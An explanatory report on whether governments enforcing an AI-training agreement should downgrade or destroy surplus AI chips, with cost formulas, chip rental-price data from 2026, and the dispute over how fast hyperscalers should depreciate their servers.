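# The economic value of downgraded AI chips, and whether downgrading costs less than destruction

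## What does it mean to downgrade an AI chip instead of destroying it?

Downgrading an AI chip means making a lasting change to the chip, or to the server around it, that reduces what it can do but leaves it usable. Proposed international agreements to stop or slow the training of the most capable AI models could leave owners with a large stock of chips whose original use had become illegal. Governments could order owners to destroy those chips, or to downgrade them, which would let owners keep earning money from permitted work such as running existing models. Which order costs less depends largely on what a downgraded chip is still worth. That value is hard to estimate because manufacturers release a new generation every year or two, and owners, investors and lenders disagree about how long a chip lasts.

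An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia designs most of them. Its H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and its B200 belongs to the later Blackwell generation. The H200 came out in March 2024. Blackwell had overtaken it by the end of 2025, but companies still used it widely, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

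### Training, inference and surplus chips

Training is the computation that creates or changes a model. A large model consists of hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips process batches of data, calculate how each parameter should shift (these shifts are the gradients), and apply the shifts. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters stay fixed.

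Training an AI model and running it use the same basic arithmetic, so nobody can prevent training just by switching off one part of a chip. But training requires more communication between chips. A large training run divides its data among many groups of chips, which have to pool their gradients after each batch, whereas groups that answer different users' questions don't need to share results.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how much more bandwidth training needs than inference, using published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. One set of gradients for that model takes up about 812 gigabytes. In training, a group of 128 H100s would have to send and receive that amount every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. The same group would need only about 85 kilobytes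 per second to take in text for inference, so training needs roughly 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. The inference figure is extrapolated from a 16-chip setup, which Scher and Thiergart call a major source of error, but even if it were 100 times too low, training would still need roughly 15,000 times as much.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement that shows how AI chips could become surplus. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that favours halting the development of AI more capable than people. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Further training of older models could not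 exceed 10^23 FLOP, and anything above 10^22 FLOP would require inspectors' approval. Clusters built for frontier training could no longer be used for it from the day the agreement took effect.

Many of those chips could move to inference. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro argued that the latest hardware helps with inference but is often unnecessary, and that Google still ran its own seven- and eight-year-old chips at full utilisation (reported in Fortune, 2025). If inference absorbed every chip, none would be commercially surplus. Governments might still want fewer training-capable chips in the world than the market would support, because each one shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement.

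### Destruction, storage, monitored use and downgrading

Destruction lengthens breakout time the most. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Destruction is also easy to verify, since inspectors check a destroyed chip only once. But it forfeits everything the chip could have earned in permitted work. For this reason, Scher and colleagues reject destruction as the default. They think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, and they doubt that a longer breakout time is worth shutting off all AI chips.

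Under monitored storage, the owner keeps the chip but may not switch it on. This is reversible, but the owner earns nothing from the chip in the meantime, and its price falls as newer generations come out. Under monitored full use, the chip keeps all its abilities, and inspectors, cameras and sensors track what it is doing. This option preserves the most value but relies most on verification.

A downgrade gives up some of that value to make verification easier. If a group of chips physically cannot exchange gradients fast enough for a large training run, inspectors need not read its code to rule one out. Four kinds of downgrade recur in the rest of the discussion:

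- A cap on traffic between servers. Chips in one server or small group still communicate at full speed, but the connections to other groups become very slow.
- Loss of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same server or rack. This goes further, because large models do not fit on one chip. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes each, fill more than ten of them, and those chips must cooperate on every answer.
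- Less memory. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) packaged with an AI chip limits the size of the models it can hold and how fast it can run them.
- Lower arithmetic speed or precision. The chip performs fewer operations per second, or loses the number formats that AI work relies on.

Researchers have worked out the traffic cap in more detail than the other kinds of downgrade, and their work shows that the right limit is hard to pick. Engineers can train with far less communication by using methods that pool gradients a hundred times less often or compress them about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator could combine both, which would cut the traffic needed for training from 131 gigabytes to about 13 megabytes per second. They therefore suggest, as an illustration, a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which is just above what text inference needs and about a hundred times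 below what training would then need. However, loading the Llama model into memory at that speed would take about 75 days, so operators would need equipment that periodically opens a fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. The cap could also rule out models that produce images or video.

Better training methods could narrow the gap further, though the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Scher and Thiergart worry more directly that developers could come to use most of their computing power to generate training data with existing models. Most of the work of training would then be inference, and a traffic cap would not slow it much.

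### What the proposals would do with existing chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps most chips running under supervision. Owners would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100 chips) in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Article VII lets the agreement's technical body restrict the chips' rate of arithmetic, memory speed and numerical precision, as well as the bandwidth and delay of connections between them. Where verification still falls short, operators must power the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

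These are operating limits, which the technical body could later loosen. They become downgrades in the sense used here only if someone builds them into the hardware or makes them hard to undo. The list also omits memory capacity, even though the draft elsewhere requires monitoring for any cluster whose computing power or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. An owner who slowed 32 H100s to half speed would reduce their computing power to the limit, but their memory would still be twice the limit, so the cluster would still be monitored.

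Article V treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and they may not salvage or resell components unless the body expressly authorises it.

Scher and Thiergart list a more ambitious downgrade: modifying existing chips so that they are useful only for inference. This would combine updates to firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip), better chip security and probably operating licences, which a regulator would renew only while the owner followed the rules. The method probably requires manufacturers to harden the chips at the factory, which makes it less promising for chips already in service. Scher and Thiergart rate limits imposed through networking equipment, such as cables and switches, as highly feasible within one or two years. They give software and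 firmware restrictions a medium rating and a timeline of two to five years, and warn that it could be very difficult to make these restrictions withstand a determined state on existing hardware. Networking limits therefore look more credible than software or firmware restrictions for downgrading surplus chips in the near term.

An inference-only chip is safe only if running existing models is safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it mostly was, but wrote that an agreement would need controls on inference once models could automate much of AI research. Coding agents have spread quickly since then, which brings that point closer and weakens the case for leaving inference chips in service.

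Retrofitting AI chips is a middle option between destroying them and leaving their use unrestricted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips, after which manufacturers would recall some of them and add hardware that can verify or restrict what they do. In one version that Scher and Thiergart describe, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Regulators can restrict the chip and later lift the restriction, so it doesn't permanently lose any ability.

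*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes monitoring AI chips instead of downgrading them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation for how the United States and China should handle AI. In Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take control of new chip production, find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep using the chips there for business and even for training, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. The plan needs monitoring technology that Alexander estimates is one to two years away. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode about the plan, put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

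None of these proposals sets out a programme for permanently downgrading surplus chips, and none compares its cost with that of destruction.

### Comparing the two bills

The comparison needs six quantities for each chip:

- V, its full value just before the government acts
- S, its salvage value: what the parts and materials of the destroyed chip would fetch
- D, the cost of disposal, including supervision
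- R, its residual value: what the downgraded chip is worth to its owner, counted as future income less running costs, discounted to today
- C, the conversion cost: the one-off cost of the downgrade, including labour, breakage and lost working time
- M, the cost of monitoring the chip for the rest of its life, also discounted to today

The two bills are then:

Destruction = V − S + D

Downgrading = V − R + C + M

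Downgrading a chip is cheaper than destroying it when R > S + C + M − D, where R is the chip's residual value, S is its salvage value, C and M are the extra costs of converting and monitoring it, and D is the disposal cost that downgrading avoids.

In a hypothetical example, a chip is worth $10,000. If disposal costs $100 and salvage brings in $200, destroying the chip costs $9,900. If conversion costs $1,000 and monitoring costs $500, downgrading costs less than destruction as long as the chip keeps a residual value above $1,600. With a residual value of $4,000, downgrading costs $7,500.

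The rules of an agreement change several of these terms. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, S would be close to zero unless the technical body authorised salvage, and D would include the cost of certified destruction and of guarding the chip until then. Both effects favour downgrading. The bills also do not specify who pays. In the United States, that would depend partly on the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

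A chip's full value (V) is part of both the cost of downgrading it and the cost of destroying it, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Two parties can therefore disagree about what a chip was worth and still agree on which option is cheaper. Full value does affect the retention ratio, which is residual value (R) divided by V. In the example, a $10,000 chip has to retain 16% of its value, or $1,600, to justify conversion. If the same chip has fallen to $2,500 by the time an agreement takes effect, and the other costs have not changed, it has to retain 64%.

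Another alternative to downgrading is monitored full use, the choice made in Plan A. Downgrading costs less only if the savings on monitoring exceed the conversion cost plus the income that the lost abilities would have earned in permitted work. The financial case for downgrading is weak where inspectors can verify a fully capable chip cheaply. It is stronger where they cannot, and where the realistic alternatives are leaving the chip switched off or destroying it.

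## How fast do AI chips lose market value?

Whether or not a chip has been downgraded, its value to its owner comes from the computing work the owner can still sell. The chip may run as well as it did when new and still lose most of its value, because customers care about the cost of the answers, regardless of which chip produces them. When a newer chip produces more tokens per dollar and per watt, owners of older chips have to lower their rental prices to keep customers.

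Nvidia advertises that the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips, has ten times Hopper's throughput per megawatt on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* reports Nvidia's claim that the cost per token is up to ten times lower. These figures are best cases from a seller that wants customers to replace their old chips.

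The research firm SemiAnalysis measured a smaller but still large gap between the two generations in *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*, which compares them on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. At the slowest of three response speeds, a million tokens cost 2.9 cents on a B200 and 12.4 cents on an H100. At the fastest, they cost 8.4 cents and 43.9 cents. SemiAnalysis assumed that one of the largest cloud companies pays a total of $1.73 an hour to own and run a B200, and $1.17 for an H100. The B200 therefore costs about 50% more per hour but produces roughly six to eight times as many tokens.

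An owner who has already paid for an old chip will keep it running as long as its rental income covers electricity, space and upkeep. Where power is scarce and a newer chip could use the same electricity, the old chip must also earn at least as much profit as the newer one would.

### Valuing a chip from its future rent

This formula gives the full value, V, of a rented chip as its discounted future income:

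V = sum, over years t = 1 to T, of (8,760 × u × p − c) / (1 + r)^t

In this formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is the share of those hours that someone rents the chip, p is the hourly rent in year t, and c is the running cost in that year. The discount rate r reflects the return the owner could earn elsewhere. T is the last year in which rent exceeds running cost, unless the chip breaks first. The example below leaves out salvage value, which would add a small amount at the end.

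Take an H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour, the price of completed rentals in mid-October 2026, and suppose that customers use it 80% of the time. It grosses about $19,200 in the first year. Suppose also that power, space and upkeep cost $0.50 for every hour of the year, or $4,380. That figure is an assumption, but it fits under SemiAnalysis' $1.17, which includes the purchase of the chip. The owner then clears about $14,800 in the first year. What the chip is worth depends on how fast the rent falls after that. With a discount rate of 10%, the results are:

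| Yearly fall in rent | Years in service | Value today | Value a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 (assumed breakdown) | $72,200 | $64,600 |
| 20% | 7 | $35,800 | $24,600 |
| 40% | 3 | $21,300 | $8,600 |

The chip loses value faster than its rent falls. If rent falls 20% a year, the chip loses 31% of its value in the first year, and if rent falls 40% a year, it loses 60%. This happens because running costs stay the same while income shrinks, and because fewer profitable years remain as time passes. At 80% use, this owner would switch the chip off once its rent dropped below about $0.63 an hour.

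Purchase prices offer a rough check. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that rents out chips, reports that single H100 cards without a server were on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July. The values in the table cover an installed chip and its share of the server and network, because the rent pays for those too. Even so, a card would sell for more than $35,000 if buyers expected it to earn a steady $14,800 a year for seven years. The 20% case comes closest to the listed prices.

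### H100 rents from launch to November 2026

Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022. Renting one cost around $8 an hour in the early market, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*, and one-year contracts were near $2.35 an hour by March 2026. Part of that 70% drop comes from comparing hourly prices with one-year contracts, but most early buyers who expected rents to stay near $8 would have been badly wrong.

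New supply also reduced the premium for newer chips. When the B200 reached the rental market in September 2025, it cost more per hour than the H200. Tunguz, a venture investor, found from spot prices (rents for immediate, short-term use) that the gap had shrunk to $0.28 an hour by November. By April 2026 it had widened again to $1.80.

H100 rents rose during 2026, which is unusual for a chip with two newer generations on the market. Ornn, which sells data on chip rents, recorded $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributed the rise to companies renting H100s because they could not get enough Blackwell chips or chips from the next generation, Rubin. Within 30 days, rents had moved between the mid-$2 range and above $3.

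By 28 November the H100 rented for $2.95, the H200 for $6.88, the B200 for $9.52 and the B300, a later Blackwell chip, for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 rented for about half as much as the B200 in September and less than a third as much by late November. The September and November figures may come from different indices, so the exact change is uncertain, but they show how an old chip can hold its rent in dollars while falling far behind newer ones. The H200, which combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory, rented for more than twice as much as the H100.

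### Why published rents disagree

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. (A neocloud is a younger company that mainly rents out AI chips, often bought with debt.) Neither figure measures the chips' second-hand prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the transaction index gives more weight to high-volume rentals and adjusts for extreme prices. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small provider's asking price could count as much as a large one's. The two measures also covered different periods, and EconoTimes warns against treating the gap between them as a discount.

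Spheron found advertised H100 rental rates ranging from about $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. Transaction indices can differ too. In late May, an index from the data company Silicon Data rose steadily to $2.64, while Ornn's spiked to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the Silicon Data index. An owner who valued a chip using Ornn's index at its peak would have reached a much higher figure than one who used Silicon Data's index on the same day.

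According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the company instead bases its index of one-year H100 contracts on a survey of neoclouds and their customers, and checks the answers against completed deals and negotiations. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange some of those deals, so it has better information than an outsider but also a stake in the market.

The chip's estimated value depends heavily on the measure of rent. Using $3.53 instead of $2.74 in the 20% case above raises the rent by 29% and the chip's value by 47%, from $35,800 to $52,600. Prices from completed rentals are a better starting point than asking prices because they show what renters agreed to pay.

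### Ornn's study of older chips

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published on 7 September 2026, makes the most detailed case that older chips keep their earning power. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on whatever suitable hardware is cheapest, whereas the developer of a closed model decides where it runs. Some work, such as batch evaluation and long-running AI agents, also does not need fast responses. Ornn argues that this demand will go to old chips whenever they produce tokens cheaply enough.

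The study compares hourly rents by length of contract. If customers expected a chip to become useless soon, they would pay much less per hour for a five-year contract than for a one-month one. Ornn also calculated the cost per token, dividing a chip's hourly rent by the number of tokens it produces in an hour, for Llama-2-70B and gpt-oss-120b. Llama-2-70B is a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-120b is a sparse one that uses only 5.1 billion. In the table, rents are percentages of the one-month price, and costs are per million output tokens with the chip fully used.

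| Chip | Three-year rent | Five-year rent | Implied rent in years 4–5 | Cost, dense model | Cost, sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 84% | 80% | 74% | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | 68% | 60% | 47% | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | 51% | 44% | 33% | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | 69% | 54% | 31% | $0.16 | $0.15 |
| B300 | 61% | 54% | 43% | – | – |

The prices of three-year and five-year contracts together imply a rent for years 4–5. An H100 costs an average of 68.2% of the one-month rate on a three-year contract and 59.8% on a five-year contract. The last 24 months must therefore average (60 × 59.8 − 36 × 68.2) / 24, or about 47% of the one-month rate, which corresponds to a fall of roughly 17% a year. The same calculation gives about 7% a year for the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and 25% for the B200. Providers also charge less per hour for longer commitments, so these annual declines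 probably overstate the fall the market expects.

The valuation formula can also use Ornn's discount directly. A five-year H100 contract at 59.8% of $2.74 an hour would pay about $1.64 an hour. If the customer pays for every hour, used or not, the income minus running costs is worth about $37,800 today. That is close to the $35,800 in the 20% case, although the two calculations make different assumptions about use and end at different dates.

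On the sparse model, the A100 produced tokens at a lower cost than every newer chip in the table. It produces fewer tokens per hour, but its much lower rent more than makes up for this. It was also cheaper than the H100 at three-year and five-year rents. In Ornn's base case, which allows for less efficient use, the A100 cost $0.29 against the H100's $0.64. A100 owners could more than double their rent for this job before the H100 became cheaper. On the dense model, the H100 was slightly cheaper than the A100, and the B200 cost much less than either.

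Ornn also found that A100 occupancy, the share of listed capacity that customers rent, rose from 74% on 1 March to 90% on 1 September. Listed capacity grew by 13% over the same months, so customers were renting about 37% more capacity. Spot rents rose by 20% despite the added supply.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Ornn acknowledges. The long-term rents are its analysts' estimates, not binding offers. The A100 and H100 results on the sparse model come from different third parties with different software setups, so some of the A100's lead may not come from the chips. Ornn estimated the A100's result on the dense model. Its occupancy figures cover only the on-demand providers it tracks, which leaves out chips that hyperscalers use themselves. Ornn also says it has not established that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 occupancy or rents.

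Ornn has a commercial interest in the conclusion as well. It sells the data behind the study, and LeoDex reports that Ornn plans to launch futures on H100 and H200 rents with the exchange operator ICE. Futures on an old chip's rent would attract little trading if the chip were about to become worthless. This is a reason to give Ornn's estimated long-term rents less weight than its occupancy figures, which describe what customers have already done.

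### A long economic life or a temporary shortage?

In August 2026, Mike Intrator, chief executive of the large neocloud CoreWeave, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* also reports that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Intrator said rents for older generations were at or above their level of years earlier. The A100 contract is stronger evidence than a forecast, because a customer has committed money. But CoreWeave may have bought these particular chips after the launch, so they may be less than nine years old when the contract ends. Their value also depends on the rent, which can be low even under a long contract.

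AI chips may stay useful for many years even without a shortage. Analysts at Alpine Macro, quoted in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), noted that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. They also expected demand for inference to outgrow demand for training, and demand to continue from China, where advanced chips are scarce. If they are right, the investor Michael Burry's charge that companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years is overstated.

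Contract prices suggest that buyers expect the shortage of computing to end. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared the yearly revenue that data centres earn per megawatt. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million. Recent three-year contracts at IREN, another data-centre company, brought in just over $20 million, and a group of five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The contracts cover different chips and sites, and some may date from when rents were lower. Even so, a customer who will pay twice the yearly rate for a six-month contract as for a three-year one probably expects computing to become cheaper.

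Rents for AI chips were falling in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Ornn's B300 index had fallen 24% since mid-October, and its H200 index 16% since early November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Brokers also told The Information that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

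Contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis does not think demand has weakened. It explained that large customers had locked up most new chips in five-year contracts, so the market for shorter contracts had barely functioned. New capacity due in 2027 revived trading and let buyers bargain. About 300 megawatts also became available when new American export rules forced operators to replace foreign customers.

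Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that did not need fast networks, while rents for large, tightly connected clusters were still rising sharply. SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an interest in a strong market. If the pattern holds, downgrading chips by capping traffic between servers would move them from the group with rising rents to the group with falling rents.

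The shortage could last longer than the November prices suggest. JPMorgan, cited by Parekh, forecasts that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. But *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027 and suggests that chips could become the scarce item. Operators would then have less reason to remove old chips to free space and power for new ones.

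On balance, the evidence that older chips have a long working life is stronger than the evidence that they will hold their 2026 rents. Six years after the A100's launch, its data centres were full and its cost per token was competitive on at least one model. The H100 looks more vulnerable to a fall in rent. In Ornn's figures, its September rent would have had to fall by about 44% to match the B200's cost per token on gpt-oss-120b. Applying SemiAnalysis' output ratios to late-November rents gives a fall of roughly 50–60%. Many customers pay the H100's higher cost per token because they cannot get newer chips, or because their work suits the H100 better than this model does.

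If new supply removed most of that premium and the H100's rent dropped to $1.50 an hour, then kept falling by 20% a year, the chip in the worked example would be worth about $11,400 instead of $35,800. It would stay profitable for four years instead of seven.

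## How long do owners expect their chips to last, and why is that disputed?

In the worked example, a fall in rent from $2.74 to $1.50 an hour removes about two-thirds of an H100's value, but the chip's value in the owner's accounts could stay the same. Accountants start from the purchase price and move part of it into expenses each year, which is called depreciation. The chip's useful life is the number of years over which they spread the cost, and its book value is the purchase price minus the depreciation charged so far.

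### Straight-line depreciation

Most large owners use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. Suppose an H100 and its share of the server cost $30,000. An owner who assumes a three-year life charges $10,000 a year, and one who assumes six years charges $5,000. The last column of the table shows what the chip's future income is worth if rent falls 20% a year. Those values come from the earlier worked example, scaled to start at $30,000.

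| Years after purchase | Book value, three-year life | Book value, six-year life | Value of future income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,600 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $13,400 |
| 3 | $0 | $15,000 | $8,100 |
| 4 | $0 | $10,000 | $4,400 |
| 5 | $0 | $5,000 | $1,900 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $500 |

Both owners pay $30,000 on the first day and eventually record all of it as an expense. The owner who spreads the expense over six years reports $5,000 more profit before tax in each of the first three years and $5,000 less in each of the next three.

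When a company changes its estimate, it does not revise its past accounts but spreads the remaining book value over the years left. If the six-year owner switched to a five-year life after two years, it would spread the remaining $20,000 over three years instead of four, and the yearly charge would rise from $5,000 to about $6,700.

### The useful lives that large owners assume

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) found that Oracle and the four largest cloud and AI companies had all raised their estimates of how long servers last, commonly from three or four years to five or six. Oracle's figure below comes from the same source. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collected the others from the companies' latest annual reports.

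| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest changes | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some equipment | Five to six years in January 2024; back to five for some equipment in January 2025 | $1.0 billion lower in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated | – |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated | – |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025 | $2.59 billion higher in 2025 |
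| Oracle | Five or six years | Lengthened in recent years | – |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Five to six years in January 2023 | Expenses $20 million lower in 2023 |

Amazon attributed its 2025 cut to faster technological development, particularly in AI and machine learning, in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation that year. The effect grew from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Cooper notes that Amazon also took charges of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

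Meta lengthened its estimate on the same day that Amazon shortened part of its own. Under American and international accounting rules, useful life is how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two owners of identical chips can properly choose different figures. Amazon rents chips to customers who may want the newest ones, while Meta uses its chips internally and may find it easier to move old ones to less demanding work.

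Expected resale prices narrow the difference further. An owner who plans to sell the $30,000 chip for $12,000 after three years depreciates only $18,000, or $6,000 a year. That is close to the $5,000 a year that an owner depreciates by keeping the chip for six years and then scrapping it.

These companies report a useful life for servers and networking equipment, which include AI chips, but none reports one for the chips alone. Cooper considers this a more serious problem than the length of the estimates. International accounting rules require companies to depreciate each significant component over its own life, as an airline might do with an aircraft's frame and engines, but American rules don't.

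If $20,000 of the $30,000 pays for a chip that lasts four years and the other $10,000 pays for equipment that lasts ten, depreciation on separate schedules would be $6,000 a year for the first four years, compared with $5,000 a year on a single six-year schedule. If a government ordered the destruction of the chips alone, the owner's published accounts might not show their book value.

### Michael Burry's charge

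In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing collapse of 2008, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their equipment would last. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

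Burry's estimate rests on a claim that the hardware's real economic life is two to three years. If the right figure were three years and companies used six, they would understate yearly depreciation by one-sixth of the purchase cost. For a fleet that cost about $350 billion and stayed in service throughout 2026–2028, the understatement would total roughly $176 billion. This calculation only checks the scale of the claim, since Burry's estimate covers companies with different depreciation schedules and growing fleets.

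Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long the chips have lasted and how heavily they are used. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) rejects the word "fraud". Under American accounting rules, a longer useful life is a new estimate rather than the correction of an error, and the company must be able to support it to its auditors. Cooper adds that managers who make an unrealistic estimate eventually have to report higher depreciation, or a loss when they retire equipment early.

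Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also disputes Burry's view. He said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). Nvidia and Microsoft both benefit if investors believe that chips last, so their assurances are weaker evidence than records of chips in use.

The evidence for fraud is weak, but Burry has a better case that chips lose value faster than their owners' accounts show. Straight-line depreciation is a convention, and American rules also allow methods that charge more in the early years. National Law Review cites reports that three-year-old H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones, while a six-year straight-line schedule would value them at exactly half their original cost. In the income column of the table above, a chip that can run profitably for seven years has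 lost 73% of its value after three. An owner can therefore be right about a chip's long useful life and still overstate its value for most of that time.

### Physical life, economic life and product launches

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks and is not worth repairing. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) puts the failure rate of data-centre chips at about 9% a year, based on Meta's report on training Llama 3. If every failure were permanent and the rate stayed constant, about 57% of chips would survive six years, and half would survive a little over seven. Repairs would raise those shares, while ageing could lower them.

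In 2023 Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, planned to retire machines with Nvidia chips launched between 2014 and 2016. It scheduled machines with the later V100 chips for retirement about seven and a half years after those chips launched. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* infers a useful service life of seven to nine years from the first group. That is an upper estimate for many individual chips, because Azure could have installed them well after launch.

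Economic life ends when a working chip no longer earns more than it costs to run. In the earlier valuation, this happened after three years if rent fell 40% a year, and after seven if it fell 20%. Older chips can keep running after Nvidia releases new ones, though the releases affect how fast the older chips lose value. Owners therefore can't infer a chip's life directly from the product cycles of two to three years that Burry cited.

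Ornn Compute also attributes most of the loss in value to better new chips, and much less of it to breakdowns. The Azure retirements support its point that chips can remain usable through several product generations.

### What the rents of 2026 settle

The 2026 rents and the A100 contract that runs into 2029 are strong evidence against the view that chips generally have an economic life of two or three years. But straight-line depreciation can overstate the value of old chips even while they remain useful. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis index in which H100 spot rents fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. By comparison, a chip depreciated over six years still has 67% of its original book value after two years.

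High rents also don't show whether the original purchase was a good investment. Rajgopal separates that question from whether the accounts spread the cost over too many years. An H100 may earn enough in 2026 to cover its electricity and still not return what its owner paid during the 2023 shortage, plus the cost of tying up that money.

A100 and H100 rents also don't show how long a Blackwell chip bought in 2026 will earn enough to cover its costs. A shortage of newer chips has supported those rents, and a future surplus would affect a much larger fleet.

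### Value for tax

Companies usually keep separate depreciation schedules for investors and for the tax authorities. Early deductions are more valuable because they reduce a company's tax bill sooner, although the total it can deduct stays the same. US law allows companies to deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in its first year of service if they acquired it after 19 January 2025.

With the federal corporate tax rate at 21%, deducting a $30,000 chip at once saves $6,300 in tax at the end of the first year. Spreading the deduction over six years saves $1,050 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the immediate deduction is worth about $1,150 more today. This assumes the company has enough taxable profit to use the deduction.

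After that deduction, the owner has no cost left to deduct, so the chip's remaining value for tax is zero, even if the chip is new and earning $2.74 an hour. That value doesn't measure what a buyer would pay. If a government later paid $15,000 for the chip, the whole payment could count as a taxable gain, unless the law let the owner defer or avoid the tax.

### How much lenders will advance

A lender wants to know how much it could recover if the borrower stopped paying. The share of a chip's cost that it will lend is called the advance rate. In October 2026, BUZZ Alpha Cloud, a subsidiary of HIVE, borrowed about $129 million to buy Nvidia GB200 chips. The advance rate was about 80%, and the loan runs for three years at 9% interest, according to *芯片的大买主们，快没钱了？* (俊熹, 2026), a Chinese analysis of how chip buyers raise money.

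The 80% advance rate depended partly on BUZZ's three-year contract with the AI company Cohere, which is expected to provide the income to repay the loan. Without such a contract, a lender might offer much less. For a $30,000 chip, the buyer must put up $6,000 at an advance rate of 80%, or $15,000 at a rate of 50%.

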